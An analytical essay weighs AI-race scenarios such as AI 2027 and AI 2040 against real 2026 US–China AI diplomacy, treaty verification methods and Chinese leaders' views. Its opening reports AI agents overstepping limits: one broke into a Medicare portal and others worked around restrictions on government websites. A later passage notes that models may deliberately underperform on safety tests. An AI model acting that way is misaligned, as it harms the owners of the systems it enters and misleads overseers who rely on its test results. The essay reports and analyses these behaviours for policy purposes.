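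Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent broke into an Australian portal for Medicare data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

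These real incidents did about as little direct harm as the theft that sets off negotiations in Diplomacy. They coincided with a modest round of diplomacy, though Anthropic's October report came too late to have caused it.

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes the visit as the first time he and President Trump had jointly addressed Silicon Valley's warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which suggested he still opposed new guardrails.

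The United States and China agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) adds that the governments promised faster work on military crisis communications. The Trump–Xi summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts told CBS that the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

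"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not necessarily about AI that outperforms experts. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese statement in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still refers to an "AI Dialogue".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for their third summit of the year. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI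 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found nine days after the summit that neither government had explained how it would work.

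Agreements on military AI are hard to verify partly because the software in a weapon can closely resemble the software in a warehouse. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because checking its military uses would mean prying into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different, for example by giving it distinct hardware or a watermark. Marking systems this way would make it easier to check a rule about human involvement in military decisions.

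Britain joined in on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. His office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. As of 5 December, none of these efforts had produced a binding limit on AI development.

### Opposition in Washington

In November, Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself.

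This objection is mostly missing from the scenarios. Their officials worry about China, whereas Sacks distrusts the motives of American companies. His suspicion is reasonable, since a costly system of tests could protect today's leading companies from new competitors. It also makes the companies' support a political weakness, because every chief executive who backs a slowdown gives opponents another reason to distrust it.

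The administration has also kept competing. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened restrictions on advanced chip exports just before the Shenzhen summit. In *AI 2027*, the president tightens them in December 2027, immediately after talks fail. The real sequence was a little more hopeful, because the summit went ahead and the leaders still discussed guardrails.

### Only talk, or a first step?

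A sceptic would say that most of the triggers occurred in 2026 and led only to talk. Rogue AI agents reached government systems and the leading companies asked for a slowdown, but the result was a phone line, a series of meetings and some unwritten promises. AI was also one item in the Shenzhen trade talks, alongside roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions, Chinese purchases of American farm goods and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. A government that will discuss AI as part of a trade package may not be willing to give anything up for an AI agreement.

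A more hopeful reading is that the scenarios skip the stage at which governments learn to talk to each other. *AI 2027* has no hotline, and *Diplomacy* introduces one only after the theft. The real governments agreed to a hotline in September 2026, when the lead was under a year and no catastrophe had occurred, much as the players in *Robot Insurgency* had wanted.

RAND's model supports a cautious version of the hopeful reading. The summits helped each government learn what the other thinks about the danger, which they need to know before either can safely hold back. But in September Beijing heard an American president who saw little need for limits, so it should expect the United States to race. Trump's remarks in November were a change but were too vague to justify a different expectation, and even a small written limit would be much better evidence.

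### What followed earlier crises

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a forum post, describes the proposed treaty as basically an arms control deal. The history of arms control offers some support for both readings.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and less than seven weeks later they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Talk led to limits in this case, but the three countries had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so the crisis revived an existing plan. The treaty didn't cap the number of weapons. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had about four times as many warheads as during the crisis. If AI diplomacy took as long to get from a hotline to a cap, the cap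 would come in about 2035, several years after superintelligence arrives in most of the scenarios.

Abraham and colleagues also cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of rivals who recognised a shared danger and held back, but it is less encouraging than they suggest. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the treaty that followed had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme.

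In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The accident might have frightened both governments into adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the convention still has no inspectors. An accident can bring governments together only if they hear about it and believe what they hear. The new channel for AI incidents could help if each government learns of its own country's failures promptly and reports them. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026, the Australian government didn't find out until September.

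## Verification and cheating

A government gains little from an agreement to limit AI if it can't tell whether its rival is complying. The scenarios and wargames handle verification differently, partly because their agreements ban different things.

| Case | What the deal forbids | How the parties check |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, both endings | Breaking a treaty that AIs wrote | Consensus-1, an AI that both countries install on their chips |
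| 2026 branch of *AI 2027* | Training new models | Shutting down most chips, then devices that detect training |
| *AI 2040* | Exceeding a shared ceiling on capability | Inspectors and devices in each other's data centres, and public research |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Projects that threaten a rival | Spying at first, then inspections backed by the threat of sabotage |
| Diplomacy, 2029 deal | Releasing more capable models | Watching what companies release |
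| Diplomacy, 2031 treaty | Exceeding a licensed threshold | Audits and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Multipolar World | Some military AI programmes | Auditors from the EU and neutral countries |
| *Situational Awareness* | Building superintelligence | Not specified |

Secret training is much harder to detect than a public release, and the AI Futures Project's two scenarios cover secret training in the most detail. Both rely on keeping track of chips, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes as easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

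### The four options in AI 2027

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare four ways for the United States and China to check on each other. One is to use intelligence agencies, which can start without the other side's permission. They recruit spies, break into networks and search satellite images for signs of a large training run. This option is the most vulnerable to cheating, because a government could train a model on a hidden server and tell very few people.

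Both countries could instead switch off their AI chips. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that the chips are off, without working out what any program is doing. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this the most reliable method but extremely costly, since both economies would lose a very large amount of computing power.

Monitoring devices would let the chips keep running. Each country would register its advanced chips with the other, and a device attached to each chip would report whether the chip was doing forbidden work, such as training a more capable model. To stop the owner from tampering with the device, the design in *AI 2027* seals it in a secure box with the chip. The AIs in the story are confident that this would work if each country helped to design the devices, supervised their installation in the other's data centres and sent inspectors regularly.

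The last option is to ask officials whether they are cheating and check their answers with a lie detector built with help from advanced AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect politicians to resist this because a working lie detector would also keep them from lying about other things.

### What a small hidden cluster could do

Under any of these options, each government will assume that the other has hidden some chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this might be tolerable for a while during a shutdown, because a hidden cluster with 5% of the former compute could do research only about 5% as fast. In a one-year shutdown, a cheating country would make as much progress as it used to make in about 18 days. Over ten years it would make six months' worth while an honest rival made none, and the advantage would go to whichever country was better at smuggling chips and finding the other's hidden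 chips.

The danger from a hidden cluster also depends on how fast research was moving before a pause. When diplomats discuss a pause in December 2027, AI has made OpenBrain's research 20 times as fast. A hidden cluster working at 5% of that speed would still improve its algorithms as fast as a leading company did before AI could help. By February 2028 the speed-up is 200x, so 5% would be ten times as fast as research without AI. Aschenbrenner's warning about a sudden breakout therefore applies to hidden chips as well as to open defection.

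The 5% estimate may be too low because it assumes that research speed is proportional to compute. If ten times as much compute only triples the speed, as Kokotajlo has since guessed, a cluster with 5% of the compute would work at about 24% of the old speed. With Davidson's fivefold figure, it would work at about 12%.

A hidden cluster matters less if the other chips keep working under supervision. *AI 2027* argues that small secret data centres couldn't compete with big monitored ones, even if the monitored ones started with safer and less capable AIs. But this protection lasts only while the monitored projects are allowed to advance. In *AI 2040* they stop at a fixed level of capability in 2035, which gives a secret project at least five years to catch up.

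### AI 2040: control new chips, find the old ones, move them

*AI 2040* combines inspections with monitoring devices, in three steps that Astral Codex Ten describes. First, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both send auditors to check that they do.

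The second step is to locate existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, each using as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

Finally, the owners move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres that the other country may audit. Devices there show what the chips are doing, and auditors check that nobody has tampered with the devices. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo estimated that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that later hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

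### The missing 1.5%

The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that China hides as many of the remaining chips as it can and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI possible. It calculates that China would then need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

How much compute China could hide depends on whether the 1.5% is a share of the world's compute or of China's. The supporting analysis for *AI 2040* estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese operation begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof. China would then have about 8% of the world's compute, so the top of that range would be more than a sixth of China's own. Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of auditing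 98.5% of China's chips. The remaining 1.5% would be only about 0.1% of the world's compute.

When *AI 2040* depicts a secret Chinese project, it gives the project about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of some 200 million worldwide, or 0.25%. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies have used widely since 2023.)

The table gives rough estimates of how long a secret project would take to reach superintelligence, depending on the hidden share of compute, under three assumptions about how much compute speeds up research. The estimates assume that without a deal, the leading company would have reached superintelligence in two years with 20% of the world's compute.

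| Hidden share of world compute | Speed proportional to compute | Five times as fast per tenfold | Three times as fast per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 160 years | 43 years | 16 years |
| 1.5% | 27 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| 5% | 8 years | 5 years | 4 years |

On these numbers, a project the size of the one in *AI 2040* would need well over a decade under any of the three assumptions. A project with 1.5% might need only seven years, and one with 5% could finish before the planned pause begins in 2035. The calculation leaves out the extra chips the leading company would have bought during its two years, which a secret project couldn't match. Including them would make the times longer.

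Better algorithms would shorten the time a project needs to train a model. A project with 1.5% of the world's compute has about one-thirteenth as much as the leading company had. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, the project could match that company's 2029 model in about two and a half years. At the tenfold yearly gain that IFP reported, it would need just over a year. If governments held the gain to 30% a year, it would need about ten years.

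The plan relies on extra chips for most progress partly because a secret project can't copy a data centre. The AI Futures Project expects much better monitoring and lie detectors by 2040, which would let both governments rule out a secret project before they go on to superintelligence.

### How many chips are already missing

Chip smuggling is a real test of the second step. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and more than the secret project has in *AI 2040*.

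By 2029, 660,000 smuggled chips would be only about 0.3% of the scenario's world total, and they would be old. Many may be running in ordinary data centres that inspectors could find easily once China let them in. The uncertainty in the estimate is more worrying, since its upper end is more than five times its lower end. Sales records don't show where a smuggled chip ended up, so American inspectors might not know how many they were looking for. Beijing might declare more of the chips if Washington promised not to punish the buyers.

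### A stricter design: no more than 16 chips

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would last as long as AI remained catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council.

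The draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two ordinary AI servers. The secret project in *AI 2040* has about 30,000 times as many.

The draft also limits the number of calculations that anyone may use to train a model. A developer needs no permission below 10²², the coalition must approve and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴, and anything larger is illegal. DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so training it again would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

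The limits on chips and training fit together fairly well. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the threshold for a ban. Someone cheating with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore pass the monitoring threshold quickly, but would need years to pass the second.

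Faster algorithms would soon make those limits too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. Keeping the same level of protection would mean lowering the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the researchers consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

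Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. The draft treaty therefore bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues believe their design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They concede that it would give up America's lead, could leak sensitive information and has no political support yet. The design would also leave existing chips in place, so a country that openly quit the agreement could build dangerous AI quickly. Dismantling the chips and chip factories would delay such a country by perhaps a decade, but everyone would lose the AI services that run on those chips.

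The draft's 16-chip limit is much harder to police than *AI 2040*'s rules. Satellites can spot a city-sized data centre but not two servers in an office. To find small clusters, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise visits. The draft is probably more convincing as a way to stop large projects than as a guarantee that nobody exceeds the limit.

### Which equipment exists

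Two large studies from July 2025 examine how inspectors could monitor data centres without learning a company's secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors would have to confirm that each country uses its declared chips as it claims and has no undeclared ones. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they describe six largely independent verification methods. A full version of any one could in principle verify compliance, so a country that cheated would have to defeat all six.

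Most of the 2026 work on prototypes concerns declared chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and the start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks that equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

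| Method | What it does | State in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Look for hidden chips and secret projects | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report cheating | Ready to set up; success depends on how loyal the cheats' staff are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for lies and inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, but some people lie well |
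| Network taps | Copy the data that passes between chips | Pilot systems |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate how much work the chips are doing | Experiments, with unsolved technical problems |
| Security features inside chips | Record what each chip has run | Some versions are common, but a state could probably defeat them |

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a network tap that gives the inspector only a digital fingerprint of each job, while the data centre's owner keeps the full record. The inspector later picks some jobs at random. The owner enters the records of those jobs into a sealed computer, which reruns them, compares the fingerprints and reports only whether the fingerprints match and the jobs obey the rules.

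Random checks can be very effective. If 1% of a data centre's jobs were forbidden and inspectors examined 500 jobs, the chance of missing every forbidden one would be

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1%. This assumes that the tap sees every job and that nobody can forge a fingerprint. Neither country trusts chips that the other has made, so Cankaya wants several devices from different suppliers to check one another, with guards and cameras around them.

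### How long it would take to deploy

The other study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), rates how well several kinds of agreement could be verified. Countries could already verify a project for which they pool their resources. They could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. That would require special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides had inspected and trusted.

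The outlook for verification is worst for AI in weapons, where Harack and colleagues expect it to be "limited" even after five years. The promise Bessent reported after the Shenzhen summit falls into this category.

Alexander gives a much shorter estimate of one to two years for the devices in *AI 2040*. The estimates differ partly because the designs have to withstand different conditions. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that a country can train AI across many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. Alexander's estimate also covers only getting the technology ready, and both countries would then have to install it.

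IFP found that, as of August 2026, none of the verification technologies was mature and most of the promising ones had not become working prototypes. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification. Test equipment is also expensive, with a single advanced server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. IFP recommends a public–private consortium to provide this equipment, run competitions in which teams try to cheat undetected, and build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

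The shortage of people is worse in China. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 participants mostly agreed on what a first working system should include, and concluded that China had essentially no research community working on verification for AI treaties. Beijing is unlikely to accept American devices that its own engineers have not taken apart, so training those engineers could take up much of the available time.

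If five years of serious effort began in early 2027, the equipment would be ready in 2032, three years after the deal in *AI 2040*. The plan halts training in the first year, which allows for some delay, but if the equipment took longer, governments would have to extend the halt or trust each other more than they intended. IFP expects an early deal to depend heavily on intelligence agencies, and thinks a reliable one would currently require intrusive measures such as mass inspections or shutting down data centres. Of the options in *AI 2027*, intelligence gathering is the most easily fooled and intrusive measures are the most expensive.

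### What counting chips can't show

Inspecting data centres cannot uncover new ideas, so to detect forbidden research the draft treaty relies on the small number of people able to do it, which Scher and colleagues put at thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use spies. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in permitted training, since those would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

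Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* disagreed about whether this gap would make the treaty fail. One expected researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what they may tell one another. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would make such a discovery unlikely. A third argued that secrecy might not save the treaty, because if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the algorithm and each could run it on a few hidden chips.

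The third objection is the hardest to answer because chip inspections work only while dangerous AI needs more chips than a government can hide. Once it needs fewer, a deal can survive only if both governments are too afraid of the AI to run it, even when each suspects the other already has.

Monitoring devices will also raise false alarms. Cankaya expects a system to screen millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in a million failed a check because of a faulty component or a software error, five million checks a day would produce five false alarms. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, while dismissing them all would give a cheating government an easy excuse. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations to establish whether an alarm came from an error or a deliberate breach.

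Safety results are even harder to interpret. A device can prove that a company ran an agreed test on a particular model and reported the true score, but Baker and colleagues note that deciding whether a model that passes is safe requires a separate analysis. The model may also have recognised the test and deliberately done badly to hide a dangerous ability. When American and Chinese regulators in *AI 2040* quarrel over continual learning, both know what the Chinese company has built but disagree about how dangerous it is. *AI 2040* also describes possible failures in which the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies and approve a model whose risks they have underestimated.

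## How the scenarios portray China's leaders

*AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2040* make different assumptions about what China's leaders want, what they know about AI and who decides for the country. These assumptions matter because inspectors can enter a Chinese data centre only if Beijing agrees.

### Three versions of Beijing

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China's General Secretary is at first sceptical of AI and prefers factories to software companies. Hawks in the Communist Party persuade him to back a national AI project in mid-2026. He is well informed because Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years. In January 2027, only about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 American officials are supposed to know what Agent-2 can do, but the spies know too. His advisers think they may be able to steal a model's weights only once, so they debate whether to take Agent-1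 or wait for a better model. By late 2027, he is frightened enough to offer concessions. In the slowdown ending, his government later trusts its own AI too much.

Aschenbrenner portrays China as a more determined rival that would steal American algorithms, build power plants faster than the United States can, and negotiate seriously only after losing all hope of winning.

The Chinese leaders in *AI 2040* are easier to persuade because they fear disorder and prefer a tie to losing. Astral Codex Ten reports that their acceptance was one of the parts of the scenario the team spent the most time trying to justify.

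| | Aims | Information | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | To avoid being overpowered | Spies at first, later the advice of China's own AI | The General Secretary, after arguments between hawks and doves |
| *Situational Awareness* | To win, or to survive if winning is impossible | Stolen secrets and visible progress in AI | A Party that acts as one |
| *AI 2040* | To avoid losing, and to keep order | Slow to take superintelligence seriously, but convinced by 2029 | The top leader, who can bargain by phone |

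In all three scenarios, China's leaders come to expect superintelligence within a few years, and the whole country does what they decide. The evidence for both assumptions is weak.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not trying to achieve AGI. He said China cares more about several other races, including those for cheaper models, wider adoption and robots.

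Spending supports this account, because a Chinese government that expected superintelligence by 2030 would probably try to close the spending gap with American companies. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

The main national programme is "AI Plus". In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to spread AI through six areas, with a target of 90% adoption across large parts of the economy within five years. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, doubts that the plan will work. He points out that venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half in a year, and that a hospital needs months or years of development before it can rely on AI. Even if the plan fails, it shows that the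 government wants useful products from AI.

Some evidence suggests that China's leaders do expect AGI to decide the contest with the United States. Chan noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and he compared China's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project, though the chips would also be useful for AI Plus. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes aggressive state funding of programmes to dominate future technologies. This funding shows rivalry with the United States, but the programmes also cover batteries, biotechnology and quantum technology, so it doesn't show a belief that AGI will be decisive. A secret military project is harder to rule out, since it would not appear in a published plan.

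On balance, the public evidence favours Chan. It also fits the General Secretary in *AI 2027* before the hawks change his mind.

Aschenbrenner portrays China as a rival that depends on stolen secrets, which is partly right. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Chan agrees that distillation is a serious problem but says it can't fully explain China's progress, because American researchers recognise real innovations in papers from Chinese laboratories. Better American security would therefore slow China less than Aschenbrenner hopes.

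American writers may have reinforced one another's view of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology leaders, investors and foundations helped persuade the Biden administration that the two countries were racing to AGI. It names Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and RAND, which runs the Day After AGI exercises. Their view could still be correct, but their agreement is weak evidence for it.

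### What Chinese leaders have asked for

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to the news report *China calls for global AI cooperation*. He complained of a shortage of chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent. Geopolitechs (2025) reports that Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), an official document released the same day, calls AI "an international public good".

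A year later Xi Jinping opened the same Shanghai conference himself. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he made four points about AI. According to Botswana Daily News' *Xi offers four observations on AI development governanance* (2026), the first was to encourage open-source development and sharing, and the second was to always keep AI under human control.

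Xi also used the phrase "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this his first known mention of that risk specifically about AI. In January he had raised it in a closed Party session about future technologies in general. Arcesati is not sure that Xi means misaligned AI. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech put more emphasis on preserving human judgement and power.

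Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks Chinese officials take the safety of the underlying models slightly more seriously now that China's models are near the frontier. When those models were well behind, officials treated safety as a distant problem. If Lu is right, a narrower American lead might make Beijing more willing to discuss safety, whereas Aschenbrenner expects a wider lead to get China to negotiate. Lu adds that the change may be opportunistic, since China wants foreign customers to trust its AI.

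The speech called for new laws, risk-monitoring systems and emergency plans. None of DigiChina's contributors reports a proposal to limit AI's capabilities. The General Secretary in *AI 2027* asks for a pause, while China's real leaders have asked for more chips, more sharing and a larger role for developing countries.

The two governments also disagree about where to make AI rules. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that they differ over the role of the United Nations and the values that rules should reflect. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The US government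 might find a deal with China easier to accept than the organisation in Shanghai.

China's support for open models would complicate any such deal. Many of its companies publish their models' weights with detailed technical reports, which has made Chinese AI popular with developers around the world. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes this as a chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. A nonproliferation regime would forbid publishing the most dangerous models, so China would lose more than American companies that already keep theirs closed.

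### Does fear of disorder lead to a treaty?

*AI 2040* assumes that Chinese leaders fear unrest, and they have reason to, since youth unemployment was above 17% in 2025. But the Chinese public seems more hopeful about AI than the American public. In a survey cited by the magazine Asterisk, more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI did more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Asterisk warns against taking this at face value, because optimism can be hard to tell from fear and many Chinese people remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

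Even a badly frightened Chinese government could respond at home without American consent, by slowing layoffs, testing models before release or restricting what AI may say. Schaefer expects Xi's speech to lead to stricter testing and tighter rules on releases. Disorder gives Chinese leaders a reason for a treaty only if they think they can't slow down alone without losing the race.

Domestic rules could still make an agreement easier to reach later. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works on the safety of its own AI. He calls this approach modest and pragmatic but vital. It is closer to what both governments were doing in 2026 than anything in the three scenarios, and neither would have to decide first whether to trust the other.

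### Export controls and the cost of inspection

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese experts at the Shanghai conference were less concerned about tariffs than before. Their main grievances were export controls and the "entity list", Washington's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The goodwill gesture they most often requested was the removal of Chinese organisations from the list, which they described as a small concession for Washington and highly symbolic for Beijing.

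They also thought they could manage the chip shortage. Chinese laboratories still want better chips, but have reorganised their work to cope with fewer. Domestic companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% of the market before 2023. Chan thinks the controls slow China's AI in the short run but may speed up its chip industry in the long run, which would make an offer to lift them less valuable to Beijing each year.

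Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the chip export controls had probably made cooperation less likely. He worried more about smuggling than about resentment in China. If smugglers bring in chips that even the Chinese government can't find, China can't prove that it is complying with an agreement, and the US government will suspect a secret project. He would therefore either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

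Chinese scholars appear to have published little about letting foreign inspectors into data centres, which fits the Berkeley workshop's finding that almost no one in China researches how to verify an AI treaty. Chinese scholars don't reject verification itself, though. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western scientists in calling for research that would let states check one another's claims about AI safety.

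China has accepted hundreds of international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to every member. It is far more secretive about its nuclear arsenal, and Chinese specialists have long argued that a small force is safer if an attacker doesn't know its size. By the same reasoning, with about a tenth of the world's compute, China might fear that AI inspectors would show Washington how weak it was and which data centres to strike first. Mutual inspections would be easier for China to accept if it had more compute, as it would under *AI 2040*, or if the inspectors came from neutral countries.

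### A promise from Beijing and a data centre in Guizhou

Treaty proposals often treat China as a single actor that either complies or cheats. *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI's plan for a 20-year ban on the most powerful AI, relies on national regulators independent of politicians, which China does not have. Its agencies answer to the Party, and local officials carry out much of national policy while also competing for growth and prestige.

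Between 2013 and 2017, during China's campaign against air pollution, local governments in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Compliance improved after Beijing sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities. An AI treaty could face the same problem in a province such as Guizhou, which has built much of its development around cloud computing. Local officials might help a favoured company hide chips, and American intelligence could mistake this for a secret national project.

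The best safeguard may be to involve the Party more closely. Chinese ministries already work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in civil nuclear power, another industry that the Party controls. A treaty could require central inspection teams and give the Party committees inside AI companies a formal duty to report breaches. Many Western supporters of a treaty would dislike strengthening the Party, but a nominally independent regulator would have little power to stop a company with political support.

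Friedman argues that China can direct companies, money and electricity quickly, but is much less suited to independent audits or honest disclosure of military work. Friedman thinks the plan in *AI 2040* gives each country the other's strengths, so that America suddenly commands its industry and China becomes open to outsiders.

He somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the plan doesn't rely on Chinese honesty alone. But American inspectors could check only the sites they knew about, and finding the rest would depend on Chinese officials who had reasons to ignore them.

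### How Chinese readers received *AI 2027*

China's censors have left the *AI 2027* website accessible, even though it describes a coup against the Communist Party. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines 61 mainland sources on four Western essays. *AI 2027* drew more than 20 articles and probably over a million readers, while *Situational Awareness* drew 13 articles and hundreds of thousands of readers. About 85% of the sources took no position on the essays' claims.

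Many sources on *AI 2027* left out China. Only 60% mentioned competition with the United States, and AI Era, a popular technology account, published a timeline that included superhuman AI but none of the Chinese events, such as the theft of Agent-2 and the offers of a treaty. Duff thinks writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves, because he found no sign of a coordinated official line.

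Readers who discussed the full story were less polite. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer website, many objected to its portrayal of China as the antagonist. Some called it half science fiction or suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. One blogger who reached the chapter in which China wakes up joked that the country had done so ahead of schedule.

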